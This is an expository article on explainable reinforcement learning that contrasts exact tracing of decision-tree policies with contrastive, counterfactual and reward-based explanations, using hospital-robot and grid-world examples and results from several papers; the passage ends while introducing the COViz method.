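# Explaining why a reinforcement learning agent chose one strategy and not another, and what this adds to tracing its policy exactly

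## Policies, and the questions people ask about them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have used it to teach programs to play Go and robots to carry out physical tasks. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. In many systems a neural network encodes this rule, and nobody can work it out by reading the network's numbers.

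Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such agents understandable to people. Some methods write the policy in a readable form, such as a small decision tree or a short program, so that a person can trace exactly how a situation leads to an action. Other methods give information beyond the policy itself, such as which rewards favored the chosen strategy, what the rejected one would have led to, and which moments decided the outcome. Whether this information helps someone who can already trace the policy depends on what they want to know.

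### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual formal description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital reaches a junction with a parcel on board. Its state includes where it stands, whether it carries a parcel, and whether the floor ahead is wet. It has two actions, going straight on and turning left. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. On a wet floor, for example, going straight on may lead to the next stretch of corridor or leave the robot stuck. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The reward is a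 number the robot receives after each action, and the designer of the task decides what earns it. The agent starts without knowing the transition or reward function and has to find out by acting.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Adding up all rewards from time $t$ onwards, with that discount, gives the return:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, r_{t+i}$$

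Here $r_{t+i}$ is the reward that arrives $i$ steps after $t$. The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

The expectation sign is there because chance enters into the transitions, and sometimes into the policy too.

Suppose that delivering the parcel earns a reward of 10, nothing else earns a reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The straight route delivers the parcel on the third action and the left-hand detour on the fifth. Without accidents, the straight route is worth 10 × 0.9², or 8.1, and the detour is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56. But the robot gets stranded on the wet floor three times in ten and then earns nothing, so the straight route is worth only 0.7 × 8.1, or 5.67. An agent that picks the action with the highest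 Q-value therefore turns left.

Many agents choose actions by comparing Q-values. Others learn the policy directly, so a method that explains their choices by comparing Q-values needs an estimate of those values from another source.

A policy picks one action at a time, but people watching the robot mostly notice strategies, which are courses of action over many steps, such as a detour around half the ward. A question about a strategy can be hard to answer by explaining each action separately.

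### Four questions about one left turn

A nurse who is waiting for the parcel sees the robot turn left. There are at least four things she might want to know.

She might ask how the robot arrived at that action. The answer is a process in which the policy checks for a parcel, checks the floor ahead, and outputs "left". If she asks why it turned left, the answer is a reason, which is how turning left helps the robot get its reward. If she asks why it did not go straight on, the answer is a difference between the two routes, such as one being quicker and the other more reliable. She might also ask what would have changed the choice. With a dry floor, the same policy would have gone straight on. If wet floors stranded the robot less than 19 per cent of the time, the straight route would have had the higher value, although an agent already trained on the old risk might need retraining before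 it acted on the new one.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why", "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains how planets came to be round, but their roundness serves no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. A trained policy falls somewhere in between, since a person chose the reward but usually nobody chose the rule that training produced.

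Exact policy tracing means following the steps from a state to the action, without approximation, in a readable form of the policy itself. It answers "how come?" completely, but Miller would still hesitate to call the result an explanation. On his account, extracting a causal chain and showing it to someone is causal attribution, and the person may or may not be able to make an explanation out of it. He considers the objection that chains inside AI models are short and easy to draw, but answers that length is only part of the problem, because people seem disposed to think in contrasts regardless of length. The evidence for this comes mainly from people explaining everyday events to each other, so it applies more to the nurse than to an engineer reading a six-line decision tree.

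The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, cited in the same review, deny that every why-question implies a contrast. They argue that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and that the right answer is then an unbroken causal chain. For a question of that kind, a trace is what the person asked for.

### Fact and foil

When people are surprised, though, they tend to have an alternative in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For the nurse, the fact is the left turn and the foil is going straight on. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by stating the difference between the fact and the foil.

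People often leave the foil unstated, and the right answer depends on which foil they have in mind. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. Miller gives another example. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain both actions equally well.

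Lipton turned this into a test, the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) applies it to a program that sorts pictures of animals. To explain why a picture shows a crow, the program might highlight the beak, feathers, wings and feet. Magpies have all of those too, so to explain why it shows a crow rather than a magpie, the program should instead cite the magpie's white colouring, which the crow lacks.

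Contrastive questions help anyone explaining an agent in two ways. The foil shows what the person expected, and so which part of the agent's behaviour they do not understand. The answer is also shorter, because it leaves out everything the fact and the foil have in common.

Dennis Temple denied that contrasts are special, arguing that "why P rather than Q?" only rephrases the ordinary question "why P-and-not-Q?" Lipton replied that a full answer to the ordinary question would have to account for P and for not-Q separately, which is far more than the person asking wants. His reply is persuasive as a point about what people find useful, which is the issue here.

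A contrastive method has to ask the user for a foil or guess one. If the nurse asks only "why left?", the obvious default is "rather than not left", but Lipton showed that answering this means listing every cause of the left turn. Systems have accepted questions with a specific foil for decades. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, let users ask why it had not done a particular thing. But Miller notes that few systems compute the difference between the two cases. Giving a complete explanation of each leaves the user to compare them.

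A foil can also be something that happened on another occasion, as in "Why did the robot take the detour today when it went straight on yesterday?" Miller treats this as a separate type of question, because both events are real and the answer lies in what differed between the two situations. A readable policy is well suited to such questions, because a reader can trace it for both days and look for the first test that came out differently.

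### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise. It is easy to confuse with a contrastive explanation, since both involve something that did not happen. According to Miller, the imagined part is the outcome in a contrastive explanation (the robot takes the straight route) and the cause in a counterfactual one (the floor is dry). *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where a counterfactual explanation is about how to alter the past to get a different outcome and a contrastive one is about why one outcome occurred instead of another.

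An explanation of the left turn can be contrastive ("the straight route is quicker, but it fails three times in ten") or counterfactual ("with a dry floor the robot would have gone straight on"). The nurse could use the counterfactual explanation to get her next parcel sooner, by having someone mop the corridor, but she would not learn from it what the robot stood to lose on the wet floor.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations can share a foil. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) describes counterfactual explanations as those that identify which past events would have brought about the foil. This overlap may be why the field uses the terms so loosely that a method's label is a poor guide to what it computes. Qing and colleagues use "counterfactual" for answers to "why not perform Y?", which is a contrastive question under the definitions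 above. Other researchers answer "why this action rather than that one?" with a counterfactual state, a situation close to the real one in which the agent would have taken the other action.

The contrast can also be between two whole policies, not just two single actions. Yao and colleagues compare policies by listing the states where they diverge and the expected difference in outcome. In their example, a fitness app recommends weightlifting instead of stretching after cardio because weightlifting will improve fat loss.

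### How surveys divide the field

Early surveys borrowed their categories from explainable AI in general. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an explanation covers the whole model or a single decision, and whether the model is understandable by construction or a separate method explains it after training. The latter kind is a post-hoc explanation. These categories would fit an image classifier just as well, and Qing and colleagues object that they ignore what is peculiar to reinforcement learning. Their own scheme sorts methods by the part of the learning problem that they explain:

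- the agent's model, where a method shows the decision-making mechanism, for instance by writing the policy as a tree or a program;
- the reward, where it shows how different factors within the reward function influence the policy;
- the state, where it shows which features of the situation, at which times, affect behaviour;
- the task, where it shows how the agent divides a complex task into subtasks and completes them over time.

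The agent-model group also includes methods that attach a separate reasoning mechanism to the agent, and some of these use causal models to answer "why not?" questions.

Two surveys, both titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify methods differently. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) group methods by whether they explain the immediate context of single actions, the training experiences and parts of the decision process that led to the behaviour, or the agent's long-term behaviour. Saulières (2026) classifies methods first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how they explain it.

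Qing and colleagues classify decision trees under the agent's model, Milani and colleagues under single actions, and Saulières under policies. All three classifications are defensible, because a tree describes the whole policy and people use it one action at a time.

Saulières's survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026 and covering papers up to 2024, lists 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences. Some works appear under more than one heading, so the figures are better read as proportions than as totals. Half of the policy works (88) produce a readable policy, either by learning one directly or by training a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original and may differ from it in some states.

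Only 13 papers explain strategies, which is strikingly few given that reinforcement learning is about sequences of decisions. Saulières suspects the influence of research on classifiers, where there is a model or a single decision to explain, but no sequence of decisions. The count somewhat understates the work on strategies, because another 13 papers that summarise a policy by showing sample sequences of behaviour are counted as policy works. Even so, a person who asks why an agent took one course over many steps rather than another has few methods to choose from. Evidence on whether the methods help is also limited, since only 55 of the 238 papers that fall directly within the field tested their method in a user study.

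### What it would take to add something

An explanation can add to an exactly traced policy in two ways. First, it can answer a question that the trace cannot. A nurse who asks what was wrong with going straight on needs to know the three-in-ten risk and the values of the two routes. The robot's decision tree contains a test for a wet floor and the output "left", but not this information. Second, an explanation can answer a question that the trace does answer, but in a way that is more useful to a particular person. The nurse would rather just hear about the floor than walk through forty tests to find the one that mattered, though an engineer may be happy to do so.

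An explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it must match what the agent computes or does. Milani and colleagues warn against after-the-fact accounts that are plausible but not valid, since they can raise a user's trust without good reason. A robot that runs on a decision tree need not use any Q-values when it reaches the junction, so comparing Q-values may correctly show that turning left was the better choice without describing how the robot made it. Miller calls this a justification, an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how it was made. A justification may well be enough for the nurse, but someone who has to find out why a robot keeps getting stuck will also need the trace.

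## What an exactly traced policy explains and what it leaves out

Most human-readable policies are decision trees. Each inner node is a test on the state, such as whether the floor ahead is wet, and each leaf is an action. To trace a decision, a reader starts at the top and follows the result of each test down to a leaf. A short program made only of if-then-else statements is a decision tree in another notation.

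Researchers can train such a tree directly, train it to imitate a neural network, or convert a network into a tree that computes the same thing.

### Training a tree directly

A neural network learns through many small changes to its numbers, but this does not work for a decision tree, because moving a single threshold can change the action in many states at once. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, instead fit a new tree in every round of training. Their algorithm, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, it runs the current policy for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and raises their probabilities. It then fits a tree to the new probabilities and keeps it if it scores better on the training objective. After 1,500 rounds, the algorithm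 returns the best tree it found, with only the most probable action left in each leaf.

DTPO trains a neural network alongside the tree. The network predicts how much reward to expect from each state, and DTPO uses these predictions to judge which actions turned out well. The finished policy does not need the network, so a reader of the tree never sees the predictions.

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, change the task instead of the training method. They hide the state from the agent's policy and add actions that each check one feature of the state against a threshold and carry a small penalty. Once the agent has checked enough, it takes an action from the original task, then starts the next decision with no information. A neural network can learn this task, and its choices form a decision tree because they depend only on the results of the checks so far.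 A simple procedure writes out this tree by following both possible results of every check, and the tree represents the learned behaviour exactly.

### Imitating a network

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, is the usual point of comparison for these methods. It fits a tree to the choices of a trained network, the teacher. If the tree learned only from states that the teacher visits, it would have no examples to guide it after its first mistake. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records what the teacher would have done in the states the tree reaches, and fits the tree again. It gives more weight to states where, according to the teacher's Q-values, a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward.

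A VIPER tree approximates its teacher network, so if the robot still runs on the network, a trace through the tree may not match how the robot chose its action. If the robot runs on the tree, the tree is the policy, and the trace gives the actual path to every action.

Imitation also ties the tree to the quality of the teacher. Vos and Verwer compared VIPER and DTPO in 17 environments, with at most 16 leaves per tree. They also ran two neural networks without trees: a deep Q-network (DQN), which served as VIPER's teacher, and PPO, the method on which they based DTPO. These are some of the average scores over three training runs, where higher is better:

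| Environment | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPoleSwingup (swing the pole up first) | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Navigation3D (cross a grid with risky cells) | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Frozenlake, 12 by 12 (cross slippery ice) | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

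VIPER scored nothing in Navigation3D because its teacher had learned nothing there. In Frozenlake, where the teacher was good, VIPER did far better than DTPO. Neither method produces better trees overall, and in some tasks a small tree matches or beats the neural networks.

A small decision tree can perform poorly when it is trained to copy a good teacher. Topin and colleagues built a driving task with a slow lane that has no potholes and two faster lanes that do. A shallow tree cannot store where all the potholes are, so its best policy is to stay in the slow lane. Their method found that policy. VIPER instead trained the tree to copy a teacher that weaves between the potholes, and the tree scored poorly because it was too small to copy the weaving accurately.

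### Converting a network into an equivalent tree

Conversion avoids this problem because the tree and the network compute the same output for every input. The conversion works for networks whose neurons use a common function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Such a neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. If $z$ is positive, the neuron is active and passes $z$ on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

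Alikhasi and Lelis (2024), in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, illustrate the conversion on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron computes $2x_1 + x_2 + 1$. Suppose that the second computes $x_2 - x_1 + 1$. The output neuron subtracts the first result from the second and adds 1:

$$y = -\max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2 + 1) + \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1 + 1) + 1$$

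The agent takes one action if $y$ is positive and the other if it is not.

The equivalent tree first tests whether $2x_1 + x_2 + 1$ is positive and then whether $x_2 - x_1 + 1$ is. After both tests it is clear which neurons are active, and the maximum signs can go. A plain weighted sum of the inputs remains at each leaf:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | $1$ |
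| inactive | active | $x_2 - x_1 + 2$ |
| active | inactive | $-2x_1 - x_2$ |
| active | active | $1 - 3x_1$ |

For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, the hidden neurons' sums are 2 and −1, so the neurons output 2 and 0, and $y = -2 + 0 + 1 = -1$. In the tree, the first test is positive and the second is negative, which leads to the third leaf. The output there is also $-2 \cdot 1 - (-1) = -1$.

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, proved that such a tree exists for every fully connected ReLU network with a single linear or logistic output neuron, and showed how to extend it to several outputs. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the tree branches on the sign of that sum. On one branch the neuron outputs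 the sum, and on the other it outputs zero. On any path through the tree, the next layer therefore receives only weighted sums of the inputs (plus constants). Each of its neurons combines these using its own weights, which gives another weighted sum of the inputs that the tree can test in the same way. The argument repeats until it reaches the output.

The problem is the tree's size, because every neuron adds a level of tests and every level doubles the number of branches. Alikhasi and Lelis count $2^{d+1} - 1$ nodes for $d$ neurons in one hidden layer, which makes 7 nodes for the network above. Even a tiny network with 32 neurons gives more than four billion leaves.

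Most of those leaves are unreachable. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer corresponds to a line across a plane, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. No input can produce any other combination of active and inactive neurons. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use this to keep the tree small. Before adding a test, their algorithm checks whether any input could fall on each side of it, and omits branches that no input can reach. The tree is still exact, and for a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, its size grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers. In their bound, the width is raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the method suits a controller with four sensor inputs much better than one that takes a camera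 image.

Orfanos and Lelis shrink the tree further by keeping only the branches that the agent uses. Over 100 episodes, their agents with 32 neurons used between about 200 and 5,000 branches, depending on the task. But the theorem no longer covers this smaller tree, which is a surrogate again because it may choose a different action from the network in a state that did not come up in those episodes.

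### Size, performance and human readers

A decision tree with 5,000 leaves can represent a policy exactly, but it is too large to read in practice. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a manuscript still under revision, Ringer and Tokic (2026) try to shrink trees of up to 1,024 leaves that imitate trained networks. Their best method counts how often the agent passes through each node, removes the least visited nodes, runs the policy again and restores them if the reward has dropped too far. Restoring nodes is necessary because some rarely visited ones turn out to be crucial.

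On a version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the full tree earned about 90 per cent of the network's reward. Pruned to 126 leaves, it earned 62 per cent, and pruned to 32, it earned 78 per cent. Scores varied so much between episodes that these differences may be noise, but a tree with about 30 leaves clearly keeps much of the performance. On CartPole, six leaves were enough. On harder tasks, trees did worse even before pruning. In HalfCheetah, where the agent makes a simulated two-legged body run, a tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned 5,023 against the network's 8,898.

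Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's readability by counting its leaves. They admit that this is only a stand-in, since a larger tree with familiar features may be easier to read than a smaller one without them, and they have not tested it on people. Orfanos and Lelis did not test readability either. The lack of testing matters even more for converted trees, where each branch usually depends on a weighted sum of every input.

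Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, show that a trace can explain little when its features have no names. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man from the screen image, had a network compress each image into 16 numbers, and fitted trees to these numbers. In one trace, feature 13 is 6.81 (above 0.81), feature 7 is 0.00 (below 1.97) and feature 11 is 11.71 (below 20.08), so the tree outputs action 7. Anyone can follow these steps, but they reveal nothing about ghosts or pellets. Traces from the same method are much easier to understand in Lunar Lander, where the features are physical quantities such as vertical speed and angle.

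Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man situations. The results are hard to use as evidence of whether people can trace a policy. They are published as charts of answers, response times and trust ratings, with no comparison to another form of explanation. It is also unclear which tree the participants read, because the questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the trace above uses features 13, 7 and 11 and much smaller numbers. Another experiment, which compared complete trees with contrastive ones, gives better evidence of how useful a full trace is to a reader.

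### The road and the bridge

Even a tiny tree with well-named features leaves questions open. Orfanos and Lelis trained an agent with a single hidden neuron on Mountain Car, a task where a car has to get out of a valley and up the hill on its right. After they dropped the terms that hardly mattered, the policy was to accelerate left if the car is moving left and otherwise to accelerate right. This policy is very easy to read, but a newcomer may still ask why a car that has to go right would ever accelerate left. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to gain energy by first rolling up the opposite slope. The policy does not include this reason, which comes from the physics of the valley.

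A made-up example shows more precisely what is missing. A delivery robot can take a road or a bridge. The road has a value of −7, and the bridge has a value of −9 in high wind and −5 in low wind. The values are negative because they represent penalties, and the robot picks the route with the higher value. Its tree therefore has a single test, which sends the robot by the road in high wind and by the bridge otherwise.

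These numbers could arise in two worlds. In both, the robot's only penalty for taking the road is 7 for delay.

| | Road | Bridge in high wind | Bridge in low wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | −7 delay | −4 delay, −5 expected damage | −4 delay, −1 expected damage |
| World B | −7 delay | −9 delay | −5 delay |

The tree, the trace and the total values are the same in both worlds. Suppose someone sees the robot take the road in high wind and asks, "Why not the bridge?" In world A, the bridge would have been quicker, but the robot would have risked expensive damage. In world B, the robot took the road because the bridge would have been slower, perhaps because it has to crawl through the gusts, and damage was not a factor.

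The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the owner fits a bumper that halves the damage. In world A, the bridge in high wind now loses 4 to delay and 2.5 to damage, so its value is −6.5, which is higher than the road's. In world B, the bumper is a waste of money. Someone with only the tree would probably guess that high wind is dangerous, and in world B that guess is wrong.

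Writing the total values next to the leaves would not help, since they are also the same in both worlds. The two answers differ in how the total divides into delay and damage, which reward decomposition shows.

A reader can use the tree to answer counterfactual questions about the state. For example, the robot would have taken the bridge in low wind. In a larger tree, the reader can find the leaves that give the other action and compare the tests leading to them with the present situation. But this works only for changes to features that the tree tests, not for the addition of a bumper or a new rule that delay matters less. The tree also does not show what would have happened to the robot on the bridge, or why that would have been worse than taking the road.

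### Many rewards fit one policy

In the bridge example, the total values are known and only their parts are uncertain. A policy alone doesn't determine even the totals. The robot would have the same tree whether the bridge in high wind were worth −70 or −7.01, so a reader can't tell from the tree whether the road was an obvious choice or a very close one.

This is an instance of a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the problem. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so a reward of zero fits any behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also doesn't change which actions are best.

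A larger family of changes has the same property, as Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had proved a year earlier. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a bounded number to each state, and change the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ into

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With a discount factor below 1, the added terms cancel when the agent sums up its discounted rewards. The $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ from each step cancels against the $-\Phi$ from the next step, and only the very first term is left over:

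$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions and the best policy stay the same. One designer might reward a robot only for delivering its parcel, and another might add a bonus of this form for getting closer to the ward. Both could end up with the same tree, and nobody could tell from the tree which reward the robot had learned from.

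All this assumes that the policy is the best one for its reward, but training often produces a worse one. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues trained took the same action in all 173,506 states they recorded, so its tree is a single leaf. A reader who saw only that leaf could not guess that the game rewards eating pellets or that it penalises running into ghosts. Nor could the reader tell whether the agent was pursuing an odd goal or had failed to learn.

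### What tracing does better

A trace is very useful for other purposes. If the robot runs on the tree and acts without randomness, the tree can be used to predict exactly what it will do next in high wind. Knowing how the values divide into delay and damage would not improve that prediction. A trace also shows an engineer which test produced a bad action. Sometimes the structure of the whole tree is informative. Vos and Verwer found that their tree for CartPoleSwingup treats a cart far to the left and a cart far to the right as mirror images, though training did not require this. They concede that this tree, with 29 nodes, may be too large for anyone to understand completely.

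Exact trees also help with formal verification, which means proving that a policy has some property in every situation within a given range, instead of testing it on examples. Chang and colleagues checked whether a car in the Mountain Car task would always reach the top of the hill in time from any starting point in a small interval. One proof method was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network, though on CartPole it was at most twice as fast. With a more direct method and a limit of 60,000 seconds, they could check up to 64 steps ahead using the tree and up to 38 using the network, which had a single hidden neuron. On CartPole, neither version got beyond 10 steps. These problems are still very small. Chang and colleagues suggest using the network to run the system and the tree only for the proofs, which is safe because the two are exactly equivalent.

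Proofs of this kind need a model of how the environment responds to each action. An engineer who has such a model and the reward function can also get the information that the tree lacks, by simulating the action the robot rejected, letting the traced policy take over from there, and adding up the rewards by type. Someone who has only the tree cannot do this, and neither can an engineer whose robot works in an environment that nobody has modelled.

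### Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, say 10 per cent of them, and the user does not know which. She also denies that readable models have to perform worse, at least where the data consists of meaningful features.

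Some of the results above support her. In Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues fitted a tree to a DQN agent, and the two agreed in 78 per cent of states, so an explanation of the agent based on that tree would be wrong about more than one decision in five. The tree also earned less than half of the agent's reward when it played by itself. A logistic regression model agreed with the agent in only 73 per cent of states but earned almost twice the agent's reward. High agreement therefore does not guarantee that a surrogate behaves like the original over a whole episode. The four-leaf tree that Vos and Verwer found for CartPole plays almost perfectly, which supports her claim about performance.

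One reply is that readable policies do perform worse on harder tasks, such as HalfCheetah. Rudin's restriction to meaningful features does not obviously exclude this task, since its features are physical quantities. The gap may shrink as methods improve, because a good tree may exist even if the one found so far copies the network badly.

Another reply to Rudin's dilemma is that the ReLU theorem produces a perfectly faithful copy of a network, and Chang and colleagues have a use for both the copy and the original. But the copy is usually far too large to read, so human readers mostly still face the dilemma, because the explanation is either too large to follow or wrong in places.

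A more important reply is that Rudin's argument is about explanations that stand in for the model's own computation. "The bridge would have been quicker, but the robot would have risked damage" is a justification in Miller's sense, so it can be true whatever goes on inside the policy. The robot's one-test tree is as readable as Rudin's argument requires, but it doesn't answer the question about the bridge. Topin and colleagues likewise say that explanations based on rewards or causes give different insights from a tree and that people can use them alongside one.

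Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations still applies to this added information. Q-values and causal models are usually estimates, and a wrong estimate next to a correct tree could mislead people more than the tree alone. Readers can partly check the estimates against the trace. If the estimated values rank the bridge above the road in high wind and the tree selects the road, either the estimates are wrong or the policy is mistaken. But this check would not catch an explanation that gets the total values right and their breakdown wrong, such as one that gives damage as the reason in world B.

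## Comparing the chosen strategy with the one the user expected

Finding out what would have happened if the delivery robot had taken the bridge in high wind requires turning that alternative into a policy and running it. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for this in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. It builds a foil policy that follows the course of action the user had in mind, simulates it alongside the agent's own policy, and reports how the results differ.

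### Turning a question into a policy

They illustrate the method with a small grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a goal in the top right by moving up, down, left or right. Every step brings a small penalty, a step into the forest brings a slightly larger one, and reaching the goal earns a large reward. Stepping into a trap or next to the monster ends the episode with a large penalty. The traps and the monster are all in one zone, and the monster moves towards the agent as soon as the agent enters that zone.

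A user sees the agent go up and then right, and asks why it does not go right until it hits a wall and then go up. The foil is a whole route, much of which the agent may never take. The method starts from the Q-values that the agent has learned, $Q_t$, and adds a second set, $Q_I$, which favours the actions in the user's question:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The foil policy selects actions from $Q_f$ the same way the agent selects them from $Q_t$. In the grid, $Q_I$ adds a bonus for going right or, if there is a wall on the right, for going up. The bonus has to be large enough to give the user's action a higher value than the agent's preferred one. For the hospital robot at the junction, turning left had a value of 6.56 and going straight had a value of 5.67, so any bonus above 0.89 makes the foil policy go straight.

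The bonus fades as the simulated agent moves away from the state that the user asked about. At distance $d$, its weight is

$$w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far the user's request reaches. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$, 0.02 at $2\sigma$ and practically zero at $3\sigma$, where the agent is back on its own policy. Another parameter sets how far the bonus exceeds the necessary minimum, and a separate discount factor for $Q_I$ sets how much future bonuses count.

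Van der Waa and colleagues' formula for the size of the bonus does not match this description. It subtracts the immediate reward of the agent's action from that of the user's action. On most steps in the grid these rewards are equal, so the bonus is zero, and where the user's action earns less, the bonus is negative. An implementation should use the gap in Q-values instead, as in the hospital example.

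### Why the foil policy may depart from the user's words

Van der Waa and colleagues keep the agent's usual way of selecting actions, although it would be simpler to force it to do exactly what the user described. They do this partly because they want to simulate how this particular agent would behave if it favoured the user's route. They also let the foil policy take a different action when this lets it perform more of the user's actions later. For example, if there is a trap in the bottom row of the grid, an agent that always goes right falls into it, and the episode ends. If future bonuses are weighted heavily enough, the foil policy steps around the trap so that it can keep moving right.

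This treats the user's suggestion fairly, since few people who say "go right" want the agent to walk into a trap. But if the agent avoided the bottom row because of the trap, a simulation that steps around the trap can hide that reason. The user should at least learn where the simulated route departed from the one in the question, which the explanation templates that van der Waa and colleagues propose do not include.

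### From two simulations to an explanation

The method simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps and records the states and actions along each path. The simulation requires a transition model, which is either the exact transition function or an estimate of it from a separate machine learning model.

Coordinates and Q-values mean little to most users, so the method then translates the paths into concepts and outcomes. Classifiers label each state with concepts such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". A separate function predicts the outcome of each action, such as reaching the goal, landing in a trap or ending up next to the monster. The developer chooses these concepts and outcomes in advance and marks each outcome as good or bad.

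Suppose the agent's route leads through the forest to the goal, while the user's route ends next to the monster. Van der Waa and colleagues offer a short and a long way to report the difference. The short version lists only what happens on the agent's route and not on the user's, which here means the forest and the goal. It leaves out the monster, which is what was wrong with the user's route. The long version also lists what happens only on the user's route, so it includes the monster.

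Chance causes a more serious problem. The method can get a single path from a transition model with probabilities by following the most probable transition at every step. The hospital robot usually gets across the wet floor, so on the most probable path the straight route delivers the parcel sooner than the detour. The nurse would conclude that her route was better. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could instead build a Markov chain, which keeps all the possible paths and their probabilities. Answering the nurse's question requires this, because the three-in-ten risk on the wet floor is the only reason the robot chose the detour.

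### A pilot study of preferences

The method's only test with people was an online pilot with 82 participants. The researchers showed them pairs of prepared explanations of behaviour in the grid and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. Participants did not question the agent themselves. Some explanations covered only the next action and others the whole policy. They also differed in whether they listed every consequence or only the contrast with the second-best action or policy. Participants then reported which properties had guided their choices. They tended to prefer explanations that addressed strategy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial.

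The pilot suggests that people want to hear about strategies, but it is weak evidence that such explanations help them understand the agent. It did not test whether participants could predict the agent's next move or say what was wrong with the other route. Preferences also depend on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people about explanations of a smart home's behaviour. Participants favoured plain causal explanations when time was short and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem. Better evidence comes from experiments that measure how well people understand the agent as well as which explanations they prefer.

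### Showing what the rejected action leads to

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) ran two such experiments on their method COViz, which shows the difference between two courses of action in a video instead of describing it. In a given state, the algorithm makes the agent take the action with the second-highest Q-value and then follow its own policy for a few steps. In their driving task, a green car shows where the car went, and a red rectangle moves away from it to show where the car would have gone.

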